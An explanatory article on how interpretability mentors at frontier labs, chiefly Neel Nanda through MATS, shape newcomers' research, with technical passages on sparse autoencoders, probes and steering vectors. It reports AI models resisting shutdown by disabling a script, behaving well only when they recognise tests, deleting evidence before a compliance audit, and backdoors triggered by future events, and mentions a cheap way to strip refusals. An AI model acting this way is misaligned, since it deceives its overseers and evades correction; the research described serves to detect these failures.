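# How interpretability researchers at frontier AI labs shape the field through mentorship

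## Interpretability research and the programmes that train newcomers

Interpretability research tries to explain why AI models behave as they do. This is hard because developers do not write a modern model's rules by hand. They choose a design and train it on a vast amount of text and other data, and they mostly cannot say why the resulting system works. The field is young, and many people enter it through fellowships of about three months, in which an established researcher supervises a newcomer's project. MATS is one of the largest of these programmes. Some of its busiest supervisors work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

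### Inside a model

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns a text into a prediction of what comes next. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A large model has billions of them, which training sets and which stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation. They depend on the input, so a question about Paris and a question about tax law produce different activations even though the weights are the same. At each stage, the activations for each word or piece of a word form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Researchers treat this list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, so they can add and subtract arrows and measure how far one points in the direction of another.

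Anyone who holds the model can record every one of these numbers. What the numbers lack is labels.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defines mechanistic interpretability as using a model's weights and activations to understand or explain its behaviour, but acknowledges that the field has never agreed on a definition. Some closely related work falls outside this one. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is interpretability, but it doesn't involve examining the model's internals. Researchers also alter activations to change a model's behaviour, not necessarily to understand it. The same people often do all of this work, and they collaborate across institutions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey of the field, brought together staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, university researchers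 and people at small nonprofits.

For years the field's most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer neural networks, explaining them completely, or nearly so, by breaking them into parts that a person can understand. This is like recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Part of the appeal was safety, because a model that behaves well in every test might still be deceiving its testers, and more tests could not rule that out. Neel Nanda, who heads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the hope was to reverse-engineer the whole model so that "we can say for sure there's no deception there".

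Researchers have made some progress towards this in very small networks. In a project from MATS's summer 2024 cohort, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross studied networks with a single hidden layer that had learned one mathematical operation. In the main case, the task was to combine two reorderings of five objects and give the resulting reordering. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible questions, and testing a network on all of them measures its accuracy. Wu and colleagues instead turned their explanation of the network into a proof of how accurate it must be. They reasoned that a good explanation should make the checking take less computation, and theirs reduced it by a factor of three. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the networks they trained, though explanations from earlier work had yielded no useful guarantee at all.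 Frontier models are also many orders of magnitude larger than these networks.

### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors

Many neurons in a network appear to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret the network one neuron at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues (2023), which MATS features among its fellows' research, starts from this problem. One proposed cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations rather than a neuron of its own.

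A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation arrow $x$ as a sum:

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Each $d$ is a direction that the autoencoder learned in training, and each $f$ measures how strongly that feature is present in the input. There may be many thousands of features, but training pushes almost all the $f$ values to zero for any one input, so a handful of features has to account for the whole arrow. A researcher then looks at the inputs on which a given feature is active and tries to name it. In another project from the summer 2024 cohort, Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and asked which version described the images most economically. The most economical version had features for line segments, roughly the strokes of a pen. Versions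 whose features were whole memorised digits, or tiny fragments of digits, were less economical. In language models the features can be more surprising. Google DeepMind's researchers cite the discovery that models represent whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing.

The sum never matches the activations exactly. How much the leftover matters is something interpretability researchers disagree about.

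A probe is simpler, but the researcher has to know in advance what to look for. They collect activations on labelled examples and train a basic classifier, often a weighted sum with a cut-off, to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier does well on fresh examples, the information is present in the model, although the model may not use it. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Sara Price and colleagues, also from MATS's 2024 cohort, tested whether language models can distinguish events from before their training from later ones. Their probes separated the two with 90% accuracy. This matters in practice because someone could plant a hidden behaviour that stays dormant through testing and starts only when the model is given news from after its training.

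A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. They usually find one by running the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and taking the difference between the activations. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. The model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved impeccably when it recognised one. According to Nanda, the team compared activations on a prompt saying roughly "you're in a test" with activations on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Researchers at Google DeepMind caution that any steering vector might also carry other concepts. If this one carried a concept related to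 misbehaviour, subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour rather than uncovered it. They doubt that this happened here, but they think anyone who uses the method should check.

### MATS and its neighbours

MATS trains newcomers to AI safety by pairing them with senior mentors. Its co-founders, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, run it as chief executive and chief operating officer respectively, and Kidd calls it the largest research fellowship in AI safety. It began in late 2021 and operated under the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative until 2024, when it incorporated as a separate charity. It has offices in Berkeley and London.

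MATS gets nearly all its money from one philanthropic source. Its *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash gifts for 2025, of which about $20.0 million came from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and the closely linked foundation Good Ventures. The frontier labs mainly supply mentors. Their donations are much smaller and consist of credits for using their models. Google gave an estimated $100,000 worth in 2025, and OpenAI $120,000 worth in 2026.

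In 2026, MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three. MATS's *Summer 2026*, the notice for its largest cohort so far, describes a plan for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The summer cohort two years earlier had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, so the number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. The planned average of 1.2 fellows per mentor can mislead, because some mentors share fellows and others take many.

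Applicants to a cohort first choose among seven tracks, which are broad areas such as policy, biosecurity or systems security. Interpretability belongs to the empirical track, along with several other kinds of experimental work on models. Each track contains streams, and a stream is normally one mentor's group with its own research agenda and selection process. Anthropic's mentors, however, pool their applicants in a single stream. MATS makes the final match from the mentors' ranking of applicants and the applicants' ranking of streams.

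For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers fellows a twelve-week programme with a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel. Those doing technical work also get a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. They can also apply for an extension of six to twelve months, and more than 80% of those who apply get one.

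Mentors get people who work full time on their research agenda at somebody else's expense. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors every week, track progress and help when a project gets stuck. This lets a researcher with a day job at a lab supervise far more people than they otherwise could in a few spare hours a week.

MATS counts 631 alumni. By its own figures, three quarters of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. Some come back as mentors. Nina Panickssery was a fellow in summer 2023 under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. The fellowship led to her prize-winning paper on steering vectors, and she then joined Anthropic. According to MATS, she has since mentored several cohorts of newcomers.

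Several other programmes do similar work. Anthropic's Fellows programme pays newcomers to work on safety projects under its researchers for some months. SPAR is part-time and mostly remote, and pairs students and professionals with mentors for about a term. Pivotal runs a research fellowship in London. AI Safety Camp forms online teams around projects that their research leads propose. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a course that teaches the machine-learning engineering required for technical safety jobs. Its funding included a grant of about $1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. People often move between these programmes. For example, MATS's research managers include a former SPAR mentor and a former research lead at AI Safety Camp.

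### The announcement of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Nanda, announced that over the preceding year it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for an approach it called pragmatic interpretability. Each project now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and measures progress on a proxy task, which is a task on today's models whose result shows whether the research is moving towards solving that problem. Researchers try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. The team asked more interpretability researchers, in both companies and universities, to take the pragmatic approach, but it did not ask others to stop reverse-engineering.

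Nanda had by then been a MATS mentor for years. MATS says he has worked with about 60 fellows, and it tells applicants to his summer 2026 stream to expect pragmatic interpretability. Many fellows first do this kind of research in a stream, on problems their mentor considers worth solving. A change of direction by a mentor with that many fellows could therefore also change what newcomers to the field work on, though how much is unclear.

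## How a lab mentor's priorities reach newcomers

Nanda picks his fellows through his own process, which runs alongside MATS's general admissions and starts earlier. In the round he opened in August 2025, applicants had to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem and send him a write-up. He planned to invite about 32 of them to a paid five-week online phase, and about eight of those to spend twelve weeks in Berkeley writing papers under his supervision. Ha (2025) announced the next round, with the same numbers, in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* The deadline was 23 December 2025, and the in-person phase was due to run from June to August 2026.

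MATS leaves the selection of fellows to mentors. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the programme chooses its mentors first and then looks for fellows who meet their specifications, because it considers mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. A mentor therefore has several chances to pass on priorities before supervision begins.

### The application task

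Applicants to Nanda's stream may choose any interpretability problem, and he gives them a long list of problems he would like people to work on. In August 2025 he told them that any application showing strong research skill could succeed, but that he would be more excited about those that matched his interests. These included what he calls model biology, the study of a model's high-level traits, and applied interpretability, which means using interpretability to do something useful and rigorously checking that it works. He held basic science to a higher standard and was fairly pessimistic about reverse-engineering whole networks.

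Nanda's criteria for judging the write-ups also favour his priorities. They include clear writing, technical skill, scepticism and good taste, by which he means choosing problems that he finds interesting and making good decisions. In a comment in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, he said that admission to his stream rests heavily on the work task and involves no interviews, so applicants can't defend an unusual choice in conversation. Someone with no research record and only 12 hours to work would be taking a risk by ignoring the list. The risk might still be worthwhile, because Nanda says he loves applications that surprise him with something new.

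Nanda encourages applicants to use language models and provides a folder of text files to give the models. The folder holds research papers, ARENA tutorials, the source code of common software libraries and relevant posts from his blog. A default file collects the most important documents, about 600,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in total, and he suggests pasting all of it into Google's Gemini. Someone new to the field would struggle to assemble anything as useful. The file also spreads Nanda's view of what matters efficiently, because a beginner who then asks Gemini which experiment to try next will get an answer that draws partly on documents he selected.

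Nanda's priorities reach many more people than his stream admits, because even rejected applicants have spent a day or two on a problem, quite possibly one from his list, using his reading material. It is unclear how many people apply to him in each round. MATS as a whole had 429 applicants for winter 2023-24, when individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of theirs, and about 2,200 for summer 2026, according to MATS (2026). If only a hundred people did Nanda's application task, they would spend roughly 1,200 hours on it in total, and about two thirds would go no further. Nanda says he designed the task to be a good use of time whatever the outcome. Some unsuccessful applicants have told him they enjoyed it enough to decide on a research career, but they are probably not typical, since people who disliked it have less reason to write to him.

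### Five weeks online

The online phase starts with three part-time weeks of preparation, in which participants read, attend talks and try research projects lasting a few days. They then spend two full-time weeks on a research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chooses who goes on to the in-person phase largely based on their sprint. In winter 2023-24, his candidates followed a month-long remote curriculum that also ended in a sprint.

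Nanda warns applicants that there is one of him and more than 30 of them, and that they will have to direct themselves. Since he can't supervise them closely at this stage, his priorities reach them through their hope of continuing. Participants know which kinds of work he values, and only about one in four will continue. He acknowledges that some find the competition very stressful. It is unclear how far participants adjust their projects to suit him, but they have an obvious reason to do so.

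Nanda selects trainees differently from MATS's general process. For summer 2026, MATS centralised the early review of applications for the first time and had language models score them against set criteria, while Nanda's process stayed separate. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* examines 23 of his trainees who had also entered the general process. Nanda admitted all 23 to his training phase, but 14 scored below the cut-off on MATS's standard measure of research, engineering and communication skills, so the general process would have rejected them. MATS leaves open which measure is better.

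At least one stream went on to rank 13 of the 23 (57%) as candidates for a place, compared with 19% of all empirical-track applicants who reached the final stage. MATS may have counted Nanda's own ranking among the streams, and because he had about eight places to fill, he could account for much of the difference. The gap is therefore weak evidence that other mentors prize people he has trained.

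There is better evidence that the people he doesn't take stay connected to the field. In the summer 2025 cohort, five people who did only the online phase found other MATS mentors through it. Nanda also helped eight to ten of the online-only participants write papers based on their sprint projects, at least as many as the eight people he took into the in-person phase.

### An hour and a half a week

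The eight fellows who reach the final phase work in pairs. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or about 18 hours over twelve weeks, with some contact by text message in between. The fellows write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, with each pair working full time for a combined total of roughly 960 hours.

Nanda mostly contributes research taste, the judgement about which problems are worth working on and which leads to follow or drop. He describes his main role as lending fellows his taste while they develop their own. He helps them choose a problem, decide when to abandon a dead end, design an experiment that could settle the question and find papers they have missed. He says this works because taste takes longer to learn than a skill like programming. A programmer finds out within minutes whether code runs, but someone who chooses a research problem may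 wait months to learn whether it was a good choice, and gets few chances to practise. A person who already has taste can apply it in a short meeting.

A mentor has so much influence over a beginner because advice about which problems to pursue is hard to check. Fellows can check advice about code by running the code, but to check the advice that a problem isn't worth three months, they would have to spend three months on it. Nanda tells beginners to rely on a good mentor for priorities at first, and to try to learn the mentor's taste by imitation.

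He also gives them rules for dropping work. They should probably try another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and should seriously consider another problem after two days. He advises people moving up to larger projects to work in sprints of one or two weeks, review the project after each one, and switch to something else unless it looks truly promising. This is sensible advice for someone who might otherwise spend a whole fellowship on a first idea. It also means that a project continues only if someone judges it promising, and a beginner will often rely on the mentor for that judgement.

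Skill and preference are hard to separate in a mentor's research taste. Suppose a fellow trains an SAE to detect harmful requests and finds that a simple probe works better. A mentor who wants a working detector would probably tell the fellow to use the probe and move on. Another mentor, who wants to know how the model represents harm, might consider the SAE's failure the most interesting result so far. Both would be exercising taste, but they would teach the fellow different lessons.

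Mentors have a practical reason to prefer projects close to their own work. In MATS's winter 2023-24 survey, 95% of mentors said taking on one more fellow would slow their own projects. Advancing those projects was also among the benefits of mentoring that mentors named most often. A fellow who works on the mentor's agenda makes up for some of the time the mentor spends supervising.

Nanda still expects his fellows to work independently, and they have told him that he can be fairly blunt. Some had published several interpretability papers before they joined, while others, including five of the eight in summer 2025, were almost new to the subject. His taste probably has more influence on the newcomers.

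By August 2025, Nanda had been mentoring junior researchers for about three years, mainly through MATS. He had mentored about 50 people and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and 15 of his papers with newcomers had appeared at top conferences. Seven former fellows were doing interpretability research at frontier labs, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. His mentees' papers include the SAE work on whether models can recall facts about a person or thing, and one showing that anyone can cheaply disable an open model's refusals by removing a single direction from its activations. In an interview that summer with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda said he could have much more impact by making 10 to 20 other researchers better.

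MATS's current count of about 60 may be out of date, because the stream's description for the cohort starting in January 2027 repeats the figure from the summer 2026 description, *Neel Nanda*. Both descriptions also mention about 50 alumni further down. The in-person phase of any one round is small, at about eight of the 120 places MATS planned for summer 2026.

### How the requested research changed

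In 2023, Nanda told The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* that the field was about reverse-engineering the algorithms that trained networks learn. He said it rested on the bold hypothesis that those algorithms would make sense to humans. His best example was a small network he had taken apart himself, which had learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. He found that it treated each number as a rotation around a circle and added by combining the rotations. He was mentoring nine people at once through MATS, and one project from that period extended this work from clock arithmetic to reorderings of objects. Wu and colleagues studied the same kind of task in the summer 2024 cohort.

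For some time after that, Nanda mainly wanted projects on SAEs. In early 2025 he told applicants that this had been his preference, but that he had become less excited about SAEs and didn't expect them to be a complete solution. He still welcomed SAE projects, especially ones that measured the method's faults, tried to fix them or compared it fairly with simpler methods, but he now listed SAEs as one area among several.

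The new list began with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Nanda thought they were so little understood that he would welcome careful work even if it never looked inside the model. For example, he suggested keeping the first few lines of a model's reasoning, regenerating the rest and checking whether the answer changed. He also wanted people to compare a model before and after further training, and to study safety-relevant behaviour, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims.

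Nanda also had a category for useful projects, where the goal was to beat existing methods on a task anyone could define without mentioning interpretability. Google DeepMind's team publicly recommended very similar proxy tasks ten months later. He still wanted basic science too, such as evidence on whether superposition is real and whether models represent every concept as a direction.

By August 2025 he was telling applicants that he was pessimistic about complete reverse-engineering. He said that SAEs had become a useful tool but were easy to waste effort on, and that applicants should start with the obvious method. He thought that models had some understandable structure behind their important actions, along with a very long tail of small, obscure rules of thumb. Researchers with practical aims could mostly ignore this tail, unless they wanted guarantees about a model's behaviour or an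 explanation of most of it.

The public announcement came on 1 December 2025, during an application round that had been announced on 24 November and closed on 23 December. That day, Nanda added links to the team's new posts to his guide for people entering the field, which also invited readers to apply to his stream. Applicants choosing a problem that month could therefore learn from one page and its links why the team had changed direction, what it now recommended and how to apply to its leader's stream.

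The request has since stayed pragmatic. The examples in *Neel Nanda*, MATS's description for the January 2027 cohort, include detecting deception, explaining why a model did something that looked alarming, and preventing models from realising they are being tested.

MATS dates Nanda's growing pessimism about ambitious reverse-engineering to mid-2024. What he asked of applicants had clearly changed by early 2025, so at least two rounds of newcomers encountered the new priorities before his team announced them publicly in December 2025. Anyone comparing newcomers' research from before and after the announcement would therefore find some of the change in the earlier work.

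### Fellows who become mentors

Arthur Conmy had already written several interpretability papers when he joined MATS as one of Nanda's fellows. Some of his early work was on automating the search for circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a particular task. He later worked under Nanda at Google DeepMind, and by August 2025 he was leading its applied interpretability team. He and Josh Engels, another of Nanda's former fellows, were among the eight people who wrote the announcement that December.

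Conmy also became a MATS mentor with his own stream. MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, written while he was at Google DeepMind, describes a stream that evaluates interpretability techniques on present and future safety problems and compares them with simpler methods. He was interested in reasoning models, strange behaviour in ordinary models, and model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods for finding it. All of these were also on Nanda's lists in 2025. The overlap is unsurprising because the two were on the same team, and the influence may have run both ways. Conmy had helped to put probes into Google's deployed Gemini models, one of the clearest practical uses of interpretability so far.

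The two streams share candidates too. Conmy said he would interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda didn't have room for. Anyone Conmy accepted this way would have chosen an application problem with access to Nanda's list, passed Nanda's first selection, prepared for three weeks in his programme and then joined a mentor Nanda had once supervised. Conmy met his fellows as a group for an hour a week and often arranged further meetings. He liked to be closely involved in projects and found it easier to steer fellows than to teach them to work fast, so he looked above all for people who could already work fast.

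Conmy moved to Anthropic after the period this description covers. MATS's updated description, *Arthur Conmy*, names his new employer but describes the stream in the same words, including the three areas and the offer to people from Nanda's sprint. The text may be out of date. If it is accurate, his fellows can expect much the same research as when he was at Google DeepMind, which suggests that people who leave a lab can take its priorities with them.

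Another former fellow, Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored in the winter 2023-24 cohort, now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. He has also mentored newcomers at LASR, a research programme in London, where he published a paper on a flaw in SAEs. SAEs were the main subject of Nanda's stream when Bloom went through it. Fellows who become mentors may well pass on what interested their own mentor a year or two earlier. If so, a change in a senior mentor's priorities would take some time to reach newcomers.

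### A second lab's route

One way Anthropic's interpretability researchers bring newcomers into their work is through the Anthropic Fellows programme. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a Fellows project that improved a tool Jack Lindsey's team had recently introduced. Kola Ayonrinde, who had worked on SAEs in MATS's summer 2024 cohort, led the project.

This tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates the activations in the middle of a model into words. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the country where a certain river rises. The model may have to identify the country first, even if it never includes its name in the answer. A good lens would show that name partway through the calculation.

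The method takes its name from the Jacobian, a table of sensitivities. Each entry records how much one number later in the calculation would change if somebody slightly changed one number at the layer under study. The table is different for every position in every text, so the J-lens uses an average over a large number $N$ of positions:

$$J_{\text{lens}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(J_1 + J_2 + \dots + J_N\right)$$

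Multiplying an activation arrow by this average gives a readout in words. The weakness is that every position counts equally, and some of them produce very noisy tables that spoil the average. In the improved version, the J++ lens, the researchers sort the activations at each layer into clusters of similar ones and calculate a separate table for each cluster. They then combine the tables with weights $w$ that they learn from data:

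$$J_{\text{++}} = w_1 J_{\text{cluster 1}} + w_2 J_{\text{cluster 2}} + \dots + w_K J_{\text{cluster } K}$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words and uses an improvement from the R-lens, another extension of the original. The result is still one table per layer, so J-lens users can swap in the new one. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

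Improving an existing lens is a good first project for a fellow at a lab. The team already knows that the tool matters and where it falls short, and success is easy to judge by comparing the new lens with the old one. Nanda similarly advises beginners to "cheat" by starting with something well defined, such as extending an existing paper, because learning to generate good research ideas takes so long. But a newcomer who follows this advice starts from whatever an established team has recently published. Ayonrinde's group also released its code, the finished lenses and an online demonstration, which makes its work easier to extend.

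Anthropic's team has meanwhile changed its priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes the team's historical focus as ambitious reverse-engineering and reports that over the preceding year it moved substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only what the models write may miss problems. Another is the growing number of real incidents to investigate. The team is continuing some basic science on how models think and how training generalises. Newcomers who turn to Anthropic for an alternative to Nanda's pragmatic approach will now find more overlap with it than they would have a year earlier.

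### Why newcomers have reason to go along

The job market gives fellows one reason to stick with a mentor's priorities after their three months together. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Those at technical organisations said they were short of senior people to supervise juniors, so they could hardly take on someone who needed a lot of help. The evidence they trusted most, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications, was having worked with a candidate themselves or hearing a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they knew.

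For someone new to the field, that colleague is often the fellowship mentor. Some employers wanted mentors to write standard evaluations of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. A mentor will probably try to be fair to a fellow with different interests, but it must be easier to recognise good taste in a fellow who picks the problems the mentor would have picked.

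References also matter in admission to MATS, where a reference from inside the field seems to do more to get applicants in than to predict how well they will do. MATS asks applicants for the contact details of two referees. It analysed its past admissions and found that references from AI safety organisations were more strongly linked with selection than any other type of reference. They were modestly linked with how mentors later rated the fellows, and other information in the application mostly accounted for that link.

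Employers' needs favour people who work on existing agendas. Most technical organisations wanted what MATS calls "iterators", who run experiments quickly and develop ideas within an established line of research. There was less demand for "connectors", who create new lines of research. This is partly because the interviews covered only existing organisations, and those with an agenda naturally want people to carry it out. Teichman's report is also a summary of impressions rather than a count.

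Independent researchers need funding. MATS had conducted 31 similar interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. Funders of independent research said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a fairly small number of promising existing directions, and fewer speculative new agendas. The examples of promising directions included the agendas of MATS mentors. A former fellow who wanted to leave the mentor's line of research could therefore expect more difficulty getting money from these funders than one who stayed in it, at least in 2024.

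Those incentives may weaken. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expect connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work of running experiments. He also raises the possibility that training people to set new agendas would do more for the field than adding people to the old ones. But employers were already complaining that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can do research independently or only under close supervision.

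## The case that more newcomers should follow the pivot

Steering beginners towards certain problems helps them if the problems are good, and Nanda and his seven co-authors think theirs are. They argue first that researchers easily fool themselves. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and later decided that it had learned little in the first six months, because it was improving a score without knowing what a better score was useful for. Meanwhile, models had started to do things that safety researchers had mostly only speculated about, such as recognising tests and behaving differently in them. Fairly simple methods worked on these problems. The team therefore thinks that most people choosing an interpretability project should pick a problem like these and find a way to measure their progress.

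### How a pragmatic project works

A project starts with a story about how it could help the world prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The researchers use this story to choose an intermediate goal, which they call a North Star. This goal usually concerns future models that nobody can study yet, so they also need a proxy task on today's models.

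Suppose the aim is to catch a model that is secretly working against its developers. One stepping-stone goal would be being able to uncover hidden goals in powerful future systems. As a proxy task, one group can train a model to have a secret goal and challenge a second group to find it. Researchers have already run this exercise. Nanda's team admires it but points out that the second group also had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions needed only a clever document search. Such a search might not work on a model whose goal had arisen by accident.

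Proxy tasks often have flaws of this kind, and the team wants researchers to keep looking for them. A lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss every model that lies competently. The basic check is whether success on the task would convince the researchers that they were closer to their goal, and if it wouldn't, they need another task.

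Once they have a task, they start with the methods that take the least effort: changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or adding a steering vector. The team's example is an investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was working through a list of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They stopped there, without looking inside the model. The explanation may not apply to every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's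 coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

Researchers can also start from curiosity. In that case the team advises them to choose a setting that resembles future AI in important ways, explore freely for a fixed period and then look for a proxy task that tests what they have found. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and accepts that slower experiments need longer. The test can be as simple as predicting the effect of a particular change, but it should concern the model's behaviour. For example, if a steering vector made from prompts about testing leads a model to blackmail people more often, that is better evidence than an SAE feature that appears to represent testing. If researchers can't find a test after a real effort, the team advises them to try another approach or project. They may extend the exploration, but only once.

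### The SAE results

The best-documented reason for the team's change of mind is a set of experiments that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2025. They tested whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. The task was to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model.

They compared a linear probe, which uses every number in the activation arrow $x$, with an SAE probe, which uses only the strengths $f$ of a few selected features:

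$$\text{linear score} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_m x_m$$

$$\text{SAE score} = v_1 f_1 + v_2 f_2 + \dots + v_k f_k$$

In the first sum $m$ is in the thousands, while in the second $k$ was at most 50. The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of request and the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe has thousands of weights, so it can easily learn accidental patterns in its training data, such as punctuation. An SAE probe should be less likely to do this because it can use only a handful of meaningful features.

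The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are pieces of text designed to trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless ones only looked harmful, because they asked, for instance, how many words a dangerous request contained. For the harder test, the researchers used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes had not met in training. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one:

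$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score}_{\text{harmful}} > \text{score}_{\text{harmless}})$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

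The researchers checked whether the SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on ordinary text rather than conversations. Further training on conversations helped, but closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' approximations of the activations instead of the real activations. These probes scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, so what the SAEs failed to reproduce must have contained some of the relevant information.

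SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. Among the features that best separated the two classes, the researchers noticed one that responded to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions. The researchers removed such differences before running the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, since it might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks. The comparison was therefore slightly unfair to SAEs, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge.

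They found the results disheartening but would not have changed direction because of them alone. Other groups had been getting similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on many datasets, including under difficult conditions where SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage, and found no consistent benefit over simple methods. The researchers had wanted SAEs to win, but according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses the paper, SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. Three of the paper's five authors, including Nanda, later signed the December announcement, so the paper is not quite independent confirmation. SAEs also did poorly in separate work on making models forget information and on steering them. However, a group at Anthropic found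 a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse.

In the December announcement, the team draws a lesson about measurement from this experience. In early 2024 it had judged SAEs by how closely they reproduced a model's activations with a given number of active features. Perfect reproduction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew how much an improvement from one imperfect score to another was worth. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports this complaint with a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew in advance. Three of the four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

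The team still considers SAEs good for generating ideas when nobody knows what is going on in a model. But it recommends probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring.

These experiments are stronger evidence against SAEs than against reverse-engineering in general. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might have lost the comparison. Nanda's team also thinks SAEs are too inaccurate to count as reverse-engineering. But SAEs were the field's main hope for breaking a large model into understandable parts, and their failure makes the more ambitious aim look harder to reach.

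### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's favourite example of useful interpretability is the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Lindsey's team at Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, which had helped keep its measured misbehaviour at zero. Nanda presents this as a serious safety problem that interpretability researchers solved with "incredibly stupid methods".

The main test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) consisted of 100 invented situations in which the model could misbehave in its own interest. In one, the model was a company's assistant and had been leaking the company's techniques to students. Emails showed that a compliance scan was coming and that the model could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Normally, the model refused to delete anything. It did not misbehave in any of the 100 situations, and in more than 80% of them it wrote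 that it might be in a test.

The researchers then tried 14 directions that might be connected with this awareness. Ten were SAE features, and the other four each came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. One pair described an AI being tested through a simulated conversation and an AI simply having a conversation. When the researchers steered the model away from the testing side, it did its routine work in the example about the leaked techniques and then deleted the files.

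Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model talk less about tests, but the effect on misaligned behaviour varied. The most effective direction raised it to 8–9%, while most of the others produced between 1% and 5% or none. Suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength caused no misaligned behaviour, so a disturbance of that size isn't enough by itself to make the model misbehave.

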